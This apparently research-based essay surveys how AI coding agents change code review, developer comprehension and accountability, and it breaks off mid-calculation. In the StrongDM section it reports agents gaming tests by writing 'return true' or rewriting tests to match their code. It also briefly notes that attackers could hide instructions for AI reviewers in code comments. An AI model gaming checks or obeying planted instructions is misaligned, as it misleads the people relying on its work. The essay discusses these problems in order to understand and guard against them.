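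Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they spent on each. For AI-written code, running the program moved up and weighing design trade-offs moved down, from an average rank of about 4.8 to 5.3. This seems to conflict with Murphy-Hill's finding that reviewers are moving toward design. Reviewers at that company may differ from the people in this survey. Reviewers may also believe they should concentrate on design but spend their time checking whether the code works.

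People's stated trust in AI may not match how they review its code. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no clear effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. If that holds for ordinary reviews, agents' larger changes may weaken review more than reviewers' suspicion of AI strengthens it.

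### Who pays in open source?

In a company, the same employer usually pays both the person who submits a change and the person who reviews it. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, often review work from strangers. A stranger can now produce a large change in minutes, but the maintainer still has to judge whether it is any good.

A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), calls the extra work *reviewability debt*. A pull request creates this debt when it arrives without a rationale, convincing tests or a person who will maintain the code. Even a correct change can create a lot of it. Suppose a stranger's agent adds a severity level to `warn` and the tests pass. If the stranger can't explain why the change is needed and won't answer questions, the maintainers have to work out the reason themselves and will be responsible for the code.

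Respondents were willing to review an AI-written pull request if it was limited in scope, fitted the project, had been checked beyond the automated tests, and came from someone who answered questions and would take responsibility for it after the merge.

Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

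Newcomers may suffer too. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it was estimated it would otherwise have been. That estimate depends on their model of what would have happened, and some of the contributions may have deserved rejection. But an earlier study found that occasional contributors made up almost half of contributors to popular GitHub projects, while supplying less than 2% of the commits. A project that turned them away to protect its reviewers would lose little code but might lose some future maintainers.

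## What happens to developers' understanding when agents write the code?

A project needs maintainers partly because somebody has to know how the code works when it breaks. In Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?*, Marty Lamb argues that until recently, programmers didn't have to make a separate effort to understand their own code, because writing it largely forced them to understand it. With agents, a developer can have working code without knowing how it works, and has to choose whether to spend extra time finding out.

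Suppose a programmer adds the backup hold to `warn` by hand, and their first attempt drops every message that arises during the backup. The next morning, they discover that a full disk went unreported because `warn` never repeats a message. They rewrite the code to hold messages instead, and they are unlikely to forget why. An agent may make and fix the same mistake in two minutes, but the person who merges its work sees only the final version.

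### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Programmers have two names for the resulting gap. Both extend Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor of technical debt, in which a team saves time by shipping immature code and spends extra time on it later. *The real problem with AI coding* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2025) credits Jason Gorman of Codemanship with coining one of them, *comprehension debt*. jduncan (2025) quotes Gorman as saying that it arises when "teams produce code faster than they can understand it". *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands.

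The term *cognitive debt* began outside programming. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) traces it to Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found the weakest connectivity in those using ChatGPT. By October 2025, Simon Højberg was applying the term to programming with language models, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. It spread further after a February 2026 post in which Storey (2026), a software engineering researcher, used it for a team's loss of what Naur called the theory of its program.

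Storey gives the example of a student team that, by the seventh or eighth week of a course, could no longer make simple changes. The students blamed messy code, but it turned out that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

People now use the two terms almost interchangeably. The most useful definition comes from *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review that Storey co-wrote. It defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. Osmani's definition counts every unread line as debt, while this one excludes code the team won't need to understand, such as a script it will run once and delete. But teams can't always tell which code they will need to understand later. *Comprehension Debt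 in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) points out that no test or code analyser can detect the debt, because it consists of what developers don't know.

### Learning a new library with AI

The best-known experiment comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic. The 52 participants were developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks with Trio. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on the library without AI.

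Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%, so the average without AI may be closer to 65%. The assistant didn't reliably save time either. The average time was about 23 minutes with it and 25 without.

The gap was largest on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned from fixing them. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

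| How participants used the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
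| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the developers without AI. But these groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from just two people. The participants also chose how to work, so the more curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

InfoQ (2026) reports Tom Smykowski's objection that the experiment measures how people learn something new, not how AI affects programmers in general. That seems right, and a developer who already knew Trio would have had less learning to miss. In addition, the quiz tested participants' knowledge of the library, not of the code they had just produced.

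### Can people explain and change code that AI wrote for them?

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested people on their own programs. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered questions about their own program:

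| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The first two rows partly measure memory, and it's unsurprising that people fail to recognise code they didn't write. The third row is more worrying. The fourth suggests that the agent users had some idea of how their game worked, although the questions may have been too easy to separate the groups.

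The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used an agent did about as well as the others. They started from better code but understood it less, and in the researchers' statistical model the two effects roughly cancelled out. These games were small, and the result could easily be different on a larger program or after a few months.

Oertel and colleagues had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write one short Java program by hand, produce another with a chat model, and read only the task description for a third. The experimenters then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

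| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking | Wrongly marked as faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% of marks |
| Produced with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% of marks |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% of marks |

Using the model saved about ten minutes of programming per task, and looking for faults afterwards took only 30 seconds longer. On those figures, using the model looks well worthwhile, even allowing for the faults people missed. But each task was a single function, and participants returned to it within the same session. The model was also fairly weak, and in trials it always failed one of the tasks on the first attempt, so people often had to get involved. A strong agent that finishes the job alone may leave its user closer to the last row. Participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task,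 one of whom described their checking as "tests pass, zap, done", understood their code significantly less.

Two smaller experiments that Oertel and colleagues summarise found less harm. In Qiao and colleagues' study of 15 people working on an existing codebase, GitHub Copilot improved performance but not comprehension. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI, but participants who let the AI direct the work had trouble explaining what they had done or applying it elsewhere. Together, the experiments suggest that comprehension depends more on how much of the thinking people hand over to AI than on whether they use it.

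### What the surveys add

InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (October 2026) described a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, which sells AI-powered tools for finding the causes of software failures. The survey found that agents had sped up code generation but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. The LeadDev survey that CodeRabbit sponsored suggested that the main bottleneck was review capacity.

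Each survey therefore identified the bottleneck as the work its sponsor sells tools for. Both could still be right, since reviewing and debugging depend on understanding the code. Respondents can also misjudge whether AI has raised their failure rate, because few teams can compare their failure rates with and without it.

People's reports of their own understanding seem more reliable. In the experiments by Balepur and colleagues and by Oertel and colleagues, participants who said they understood their code better also did better on the tests. So the LeadDev respondents who said they grasped the intent of AI-written code but not every detail were probably right.

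Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 practitioner sources, mostly blog posts and articles. The writers describe engineers avoiding parts of a system they no longer trust and spending hours investigating problems that once took ten minutes to fix. These accounts give a good idea of what the problem looks like from inside a team, but they can't show how common it is, because the researchers searched for people who had written about it.

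### Does reading a diff make up for not writing it?

Developers who read an agent's code probably gain some of the understanding they would have got from writing it. In the web game experiment, the seven agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, which was still below the chatbot users' average. The six who accepted changes by simply sending the next prompt averaged 62%. But the file-by-file group already knew more about web programming, and they may not have read every file they accepted.

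AI-written code may be unusually hard to check by reading. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a reviewer can often catch a human mistake by thinking differently from the author, whereas a model's code looks plausible even when it is wrong. People also tend to trust automated output too readily.

How much developers learn from reading code depends on what they already know. LaToza's *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs* describes an earlier experiment in which an experienced developer looked at a function and concluded within a minute that it was "just updating a cache". Two less experienced developers were still describing it step by step 38 and 51 minutes into the task. If delegating to agents leaves developers with less background knowledge, they will take longer to read the next diff and learn less from it.

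Evidence is mixed on whether asking the agent to explain its code helps developers understand it. It worked well for a handful of Shen and Tamkin's participants, but 21 of the 25 AI users with recordings asked for at least one explanation, and the group still scored much lower than the developers without AI. In the web game experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the codebase averaged 64% on comprehension, the lowest of the four ways of prompting it, though they may have asked because they were already lost. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) found that students who used AI mainly for explanations and debugging did no better in assessments without AI.

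Broader research on learning is a little more encouraging. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found in a study of 211 participants that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, mostly among those who used it to explain concepts. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, assistance lowered later unaided performance, mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In both cases people chose how to use the AI, so these patterns have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's table.

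Developers are often advised to write the plan themselves. Tavantzis and colleagues quote one who writes the function names, types and interfaces and leaves the agent to fill them in. None of these experiments tested this directly. The closest evidence is that nine students who translated the game's requirements into technical instructions averaged 74% on comprehension, compared with 65% for the 25 who copied the requirements into the prompt. The two groups had similar background knowledge, though some students used both methods. To write technical instructions, a student has to decide how the code should work, which is probably why planning would help. Reading an agent's plan doesn't require those decisions, even if the agent also writes a second version as an essay to build the reader's intuition, as Willison (2026) describes.

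To rewrite part of the code by hand, a developer could either retype the agent's suggestion or solve that part of the problem again without looking at the agent's answer. Some practitioners recommend retyping to build a mental model through muscle memory, but Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between people who retyped the assistant's code and people who pasted it, so retyping looks like a waste of time. Solving the problem again is much closer to writing the code yourself, which has the best evidence, since people who wrote their own code understood more in all three of the larger experiments. But nobody has yet shown that rewriting one part of an agent's program helps a developer understand the rest.

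### Compilers, libraries and colleagues

Developers have always depended on code they never read. Hardly anyone inspects the instructions a compiler produces, and most programs rely on libraries that the developers know only from the documentation. LaToza notes that programmers have long been told not to think too much about the code they reuse, and that this freed them to build more. The indexing program that Parnas used as an example in 1972 now takes only a few lines with a modern library. If this kind of ignorance was beneficial, it isn't obvious why ignorance of an agent's code should count as debt.

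The comparison with compilers is the weakest, because a compiler translates a language with precise rules, and programmers keep editing the original rather than the output. An agent works from an ambiguous request, and the team then has to maintain the code it writes. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed over 1,000 files in 100 popular projects and found that people made the large majority of later changes to AI-generated files. The data predate the newest agents, so this may already have begun to change. If agents took over nearly all of that work and did it reliably, their code would become more like compiler output.

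Libraries are a better comparison. A developer can treat an agent-written date parser much like a library if it has a small interface and thorough tests. But a popular library also has maintainers who understand it and thousands of users who have run into its faults, while code that an agent wrote yesterday for one team may have neither. The details hidden behind the interface can also turn out to matter, which programmers call a leaky abstraction. A parser that passes its tests might still be too slow for a million dates, and then somebody has to read its code.

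LaToza suggests having small expert teams build the difficult parts as libraries, while everyone else uses language models to create small, short-lived programs on top of them. Most people could then work safely with little understanding of the code. This arrangement doesn't help a team whose agents also write the difficult parts.

The closest comparison to agent-written code is code written by a colleague. Tavantzis and colleagues accept that no developer needs to understand everything, as long as someone on the team can fill the gap. A programmer who has never read the backup code can ask the person who wrote it. If an agent wrote it and a colleague merged it after a quick look, there may be nobody to ask. But a colleague who delegated the code may still know something about it. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people knew the code they had prompted for much better than code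 they had never seen.

### Explanations on demand

Unlike most libraries, AI-written code comes with an agent that can answer questions about it at any time. For questions about what a piece of code does, this is better than outdated documentation or a busy colleague. The agent's answers aren't always right or complete, as the *SWE Atlas* scores show, but a developer can often check them by running the program.

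Questions about reasons are harder. When LaToza and Brad Myers asked developers in 2010 which questions about code were hard to answer, the largest group concerned rationale, such as why the code was written a certain way and whether that was deliberate. The code often doesn't contain the answer. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that an AI may make up a plausible reason, and would rather be told that the reason is unknown. A team can reduce this risk by recording its reasons when it makes a decision, provided somebody knows them at the time.

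A developer also has to know what to ask. Someone about to silence warnings during repairs has no reason to ask whether `warn` repeats its messages unless they already suspect that it doesn't. They can ask what might go wrong, and a good agent may well mention this, but then they are relying on the agent to judge which facts about the program matter.

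## Should a human still have to review every change?

A developer who asks an agent what might go wrong with a change already delegates part of the review to it. In June 2026, Monperrus argued that agents should do nearly all of the review, and that teams should stop requiring a person to approve every change. A few teams have gone further and stopped reading code at all. Whether they are right depends on how many faults agent reviewers miss, and on what other reasons there are to trust code that nobody has read.

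### The case for ending compulsory review

The argument in *The End of Code Review* has three claims:

1. *Agents can serve every purpose of review, faster and at lower cost.* They can compare a change with the whole file, the tests and the history of each function. They can also look for security flaws, enforce conventions that older tools can't check, and write explanations for the team.
2. *Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end.* An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines containing subtle mistakes that a person won't spot in a diff. The reviewer approves because the code looks right and the tests pass, so approval becomes a rubber stamp. Reviewers also can't keep pace with agents, and the queue then limits how fast the team can deliver.
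3. *The costs of compulsory review now exceed its benefits.* Monperrus puts the cost at 10 to 15% of developers' working time in large organisations, plus the delay. That cost stays constant, while the set of bugs that only a person would catch shrinks as agents improve.

Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. The paper's conclusion adds changes that depend on requirements the agent hasn't been given. People would also step in when a reviewing agent reports uncertainty. An independent agent's approval would be enough for ordinary features, bug fixes, refactoring and library updates.

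The paper presents no new experiment, and the evidence it collects is uneven. Its main measure of agents' ability is SWE-bench, which tests whether they can write a fix, not whether they can find faults in someone else's code. As evidence of rubber-stamping, it cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates these agents and so can't show how people review their code. Monperrus lists the team's shared awareness of the code among the purposes of review but never explains how agents would serve it. He does concede that teams may lose informal conversations, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

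Monperrus also considers the objection that only people can judge whether a change fits the architecture, and replies that reviewers of pull requests seldom do this anyway, so teams should protect the architecture through design documents and separate reviews. The claim about reviewers fits what Bacchelli and Bird found. But a fifty-first `print` arrives in an ordinary pull request, long after the team wrote the design document, and a person or a tool still has to check the change against that document.

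### A factory where nobody reads the code

*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a team that has already done away with human review. StrongDM sells software that controls who may access a company's systems. In July 2025, three of its engineers started a "software factory" whose rules forbid people to write or review code. They write specifications, and agents do the rest. This arrangement is also called the "Dark Factory", after factories whose robots work with the lights off.

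The team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the agents took shortcuts such as writing `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing the work. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, which describe from start to finish what a user wants to do, and often kept them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the code couldn't see them. The team uses a model to judge how often the software would probably satisfy the user, and calls this fraction "satisfaction".

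To run these scenarios safely, the agents built working imitations of Slack, Google Drive and other services the product connects to. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

The team already had working demonstrations when Willison visited in October 2025. But he was worried by the team's advice to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, and wrote that the approach would interest him far less if it really added $20,000 a month to the cost of each engineer. McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but it gives no figures for defects or outages, so readers can't judge from it how reliable the software is.

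In 2024, Osmani advised developers to review every line of generated code. By September 2026, Osmani instead advised that every change needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it, but that this person needn't read every line (Osmani, 2026, *The Code Nobody Reads*). How soon a team can stop reading the code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss.

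Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, describes Anthropic's practice from the inside. An automated reviewer examines nearly every pull request there, but a person still approves each merge and decides how closely to read the code. The typical engineer merges about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Osmani says nobody carefully reads eight times as much. A person's approval at Anthropic may therefore mean much less than it once did, as Monperrus's second claim predicts.

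### What merge rates can't show

One study seems to count heavily against leaving review to agents. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests from projects where agents write code. They compared outcomes among the 2,456 that had received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer:

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
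|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

The gap of 23 percentage points doesn't show that agents' reviews caused fewer changes to merge. No agent in the data gave a formal approval, so a person probably still made the decision in most projects. A pull request that interested no maintainer would get no human comments and would be unlikely to merge. The higher share still open fits this explanation. The two groups may also have come from different projects or contained different kinds of change.

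A low merge rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a reviewer who blocks changes with serious faults will have a lower rate than one who approves everything.

Chowdhury and Ferdous suggest that noisy comments led people to abandon changes. By their measure, the comments were mostly noise on 60.2% of the 98 closed pull requests that only agents had reviewed. But they didn't measure the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. They acknowledge that their results show only correlation. A project could test for causation by assigning reviewers to changes at random.

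### How many bugs do agent reviewers find?

A more informative test is to give reviewers changes that contain confirmed bugs and count how many they find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. People had caught half of the bugs during review and the other half only after the change had merged. Each agent received a change that introduced a bug, with no hint that there was one, and got credit if any of its five most important findings described the bug.

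| Reviewer | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people missed in review | All bugs | All bugs, agent and people combined | Added by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 68.2% | 20.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 74.5% | 17.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 73.3% | 15.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 82.1% | 10.2 points |

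The last two columns follow from the first two, because people caught every bug in one half and none in the other. Those two columns are the best support for Monperrus's third claim. Between February and July 2026, as the best agent went from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, people's unique contribution fell by half. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97, much less than an engineer's time.

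But the researchers chose equal numbers of the two kinds of bug, so the table doesn't show what share of bugs people normally catch. It also leaves out any bug that nobody has found. The combined column assumes that people review just as well after an agent has reviewed the code. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents' reviews drew experts' attention toward minor issues. The experts found more of those, but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

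Agents also performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 tasks from two very large private codebases at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, so the agents more often needed knowledge of the project, which a reviewer also needs to judge design.

The benchmark provides little direct evidence about design, because the researchers removed comments about style, naming and refactoring. Among the remaining bugs, people did better than agents on those affecting maintainability (an odds ratio of 2.7), while agents did better on severe bugs. Human reviewers may therefore add the most on design and maintainability, which tests of agent reviewers largely leave out.

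Other benchmarks give much lower figures. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), systems including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review found about 40% of the issues. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best of their reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, detected about a third of known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, detected 8.1%.

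Older models explain part of the difference, and the choice of bugs probably explains more. To find the change that introduced a bug, both Yang's and Pereira's teams looked up the last edit to the faulty lines. But that edit may only have moved a line that was already wrong. Yang's team had a model check for this and discarded 37% of the pairs it examined. Pereira's team describes no such check, so some of its reviewers may have been counted as missing bugs that were there before the change.

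Pereira's results are still a useful warning to anyone buying a review tool. Gemini Code Assist rarely found the known defect, yet 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that judges its reviewer by whether the comments seem sensible could easily overlook how much it misses. Osmani reports a similar contrast in Anthropic's figures. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, but Anthropic found that automated review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had already got past the company's other checks, so they were probably harder to catch than average.

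When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the right file. In Yang and colleagues' runs with six leading models, the agent opened the faulty file 95.6% of the time but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. Sometimes the agent trusted what a comment or description said about the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the code didn't do what a comment and the description said it was meant to do, and every model endorsed the faulty line.

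An attacker could exploit this trust by hiding instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or other text in the code. Monperrus accepts that nobody has a complete defence against such attacks, and that they don't work on human reviewers.

### When two reviewers miss the same bug

Monperrus's main answer to missed bugs is to have several agents review each change and require all of them to approve it. How much this helps depends on whether they miss different bugs. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a defect with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, which is 0 if they miss bugs independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. Then:

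probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects and their misses are independent, 0.2² = 4% of defects get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, this rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, so out of 1,000 defects, 120 get through instead of 40. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches none of the 200 defects that the first missed.

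Coding agents can make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write the same program from a specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, kept the 48 programs that passed 200 tests, and ran each one on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

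Many of these failures came from the same geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but the smallest circle containing them can be much smaller. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them is enormous, while the smallest circle containing them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. A reviewing agent with the same misconception would approve the code.

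Having three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so a second opinion can help even when mistakes are correlated. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43 to 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but less than 30% when the same model wrote all of them.

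Both studies concern agents writing code. *Broken by Default* (2026) directly tests whether models recognise their own mistakes when reviewing code. The researchers took 89 pieces of code that a formal tool had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to look for security flaws. The models missed 19 (21.3%). So even the model that wrote the code usually caught the flaw, at least when told what kind of problem to look for.

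Adding agents helped much less in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol missed 42.7% of the bugs. If three such reviews had been independent, all three would have missed only 0.427³, or about 8%. When another agent merged three reviews into one list, the top five findings still missed 39.2%. Correlation between the reviewers isn't the only cause, since some bugs are hard for any reviewer and the merging agent may have dropped correct findings. The extra reviews more than tripled the cost, and telling a single agent to be more comprehensive worked better.

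The evidence that using different models helps is mixed. In Yang's benchmark, three reviews by three different models missed 40.2%, slightly more than three by the same model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit in a small experiment with 150 planted errors. When the work was written by Claude, two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer and not because it was a different model.

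Better models alone may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors. Requiring every agent to approve a change can also block good changes, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models often reject correct code. If three independent reviewers each wrongly rejected 10% of good changes, together they would block 27% of them.

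People seem to provide a more independent check than a second agent does. In Yang's data, people missed half of the bugs and Opus 5 missed 28.1%, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed 14.1% of the bugs. Both actually missed 17.9%, a correlation of only about 0.17. That number depends on the researchers' choice of bugs, but it suggests that a person can catch things that a second agent would not, provided they read the change rather than glance at the diff.

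### What tests and hidden scenarios can replace

Much of code review is checking how a program behaves, and running the program is often a better way to do that. Unlike a reviewer's judgment, a test's result isn't affected by fatigue or by comments in the code. But tests cover only the cases someone has thought of. All 48 of Ron and colleagues' programs passed the first 200 tests, but 21 of them failed at least one of the next million.

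Hidden scenarios like StrongDM's fix a different weakness, which is that agents can write code to fit the tests they see. In the server-monitoring program, one scenario might be: "A disk fills up during a repair and is still full when the technician finishes. The operator is told." Code that silenced `warn` with an early `return` would fail it. But a person or another agent first has to think of a problem that outlasts the repair. An agent that overlooked this case when writing the code might overlook it again when writing scenarios.

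StrongDM's measure also depends on a model to judge whether users would be satisfied. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the model that writes the code and the model that judges it may have the same blind spots. Having people write the scenarios and using exact checks where possible would reduce that risk.

Scenarios also check only behaviour, so a team that stops reading the code needs something else to check its design constraints, such as the build script in the earlier example.

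### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

A formal proof can cover every possible case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only source code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The code was 17 million lines long. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

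The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within about a day. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the four checks behind that decision:

1. *Does the code prove the right statement?* Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts had examined before.
2. *Does it compile?* Dozens of people reported that it did, and their exported proof files were identical. Each needed about 100 gigabytes of memory.
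3. *Has anything changed the meaning of the statement?* A definition altered somewhere in 17 million lines could make a false proof look valid. The community restated the hypothesis in a file that used only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement.
4. *Could Lean itself be wrong?* Several independently written checkers examined the exported proof. One accepted it in under 28 minutes.

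Lean is designed so that people need to trust only the kernel, a small program that checks the proof. They don't have to trust Claude or understand the proof, but they do need to be sure that the statement is the right one and that the checker is sound. The third check has much the same purpose as keeping scenarios away from coding agents, since both stop the author of the work from changing the standard it has to meet.

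A team could accept some software on the basis of a proof, without reading the code. A sorting function, for example, is correct if its output is in order and contains exactly the items it received. For most programs, nobody can write down everything that counts as correct. The team could prove that `warn` eventually reports every problem that remains after a repair, but only if somebody thought to require it and defined when a repair ends. A proof also can't show that operators will understand the message or that they wanted it, and people often discover what they want from a program only after using it.

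Even a careful specification can be ambiguous. Ron and colleagues used one that was written before 1986 and that researchers have studied for decades. It left open how to measure an angle, and some of the agents' programs failed because they used a different method from the reference program.

Like a passing test, a proof that code behaves correctly doesn't show that the design is good. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), the new proof of the hypothesis still lacks a complete human explanation. Mathematicians can accept the result now and work out the explanation later, because the hypothesis won't change in the meantime. A software team may need to understand its program sooner, because it may have to change it next week.

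### Who answers for the change?

Aviator, which makes developer tools, once declared code review dead. Its follow-up, *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong*, reports that the objection with the most support was that agents can't take accountability. At present the person who prompted the agent is accountable, which Aviator considers inappropriate and unsustainable at scale. Aviator proposes that people set the constraints and acceptance criteria instead of reading diffs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues the opposite, that no AI-generated change should bypass validation by an accountable person.

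The law offers little guidance so far. A Stanford Law School post discusses who would be liable if an access system failed because of an error in code that no human had seen: the engineers who designed the factory, the company that provided the model, or the company that sold the product. Customers would also struggle to judge an honest description of how such software was made, because there is no standard for how high a satisfaction score should be. Vendors' contracts still disclaim liability in the same terms as when people reviewed every line. The post doesn't describe an actual failure or lawsuit, so it can't show how a court would rule.

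Being accountable for code doesn't always require reading it. Companies already answer for products that contain libraries their developers have never read. But naming an owner doesn't find bugs, and it is unfair to blame someone for a fault they had no realistic chance of catching. For a person's approval to be meaningful, the company has to give them either time to read the change or other evidence that is good enough to rely on.

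The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can work without human supervision only on narrow changes with minor consequences, and that an accountable person should make the final decision on the rest. Monperrus also keeps people for high-risk changes. They differ mainly over the large amount of ordinary work in between. Monperrus includes bug fixes among the changes that agents could approve alone. Yang's benchmark gives some reason for caution, because agents were less likely to find a bug in a bug fix than in a new feature, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change.

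## How should a team decide what people review, and how?

A bug fix may correct a misspelt label or the code that charges customers' cards, so "bug fix" is too broad a category for deciding how closely to review a change. Teams that never decide this tend to fall into a habit they didn't choose. *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the vendor Faros AI in which merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Its author, Osmani, explains that reviewers couldn't keep up, though nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

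### When does reading pay?

A person should read a change when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

(p × d × H) + L > C

Here *p* is the chance that the change contains a defect, *d* is the chance that the reader catches it, *H* is the harm the defect would do if missed, *L* is the value of what the reader learns, and *C* is the cost of reading.

The dollar figures in this section are illustrative. Suppose 5% of changes contain a defect, a reader catches half of them, and one read takes $100 of an engineer's time. If we ignore learning, reading breaks even when:

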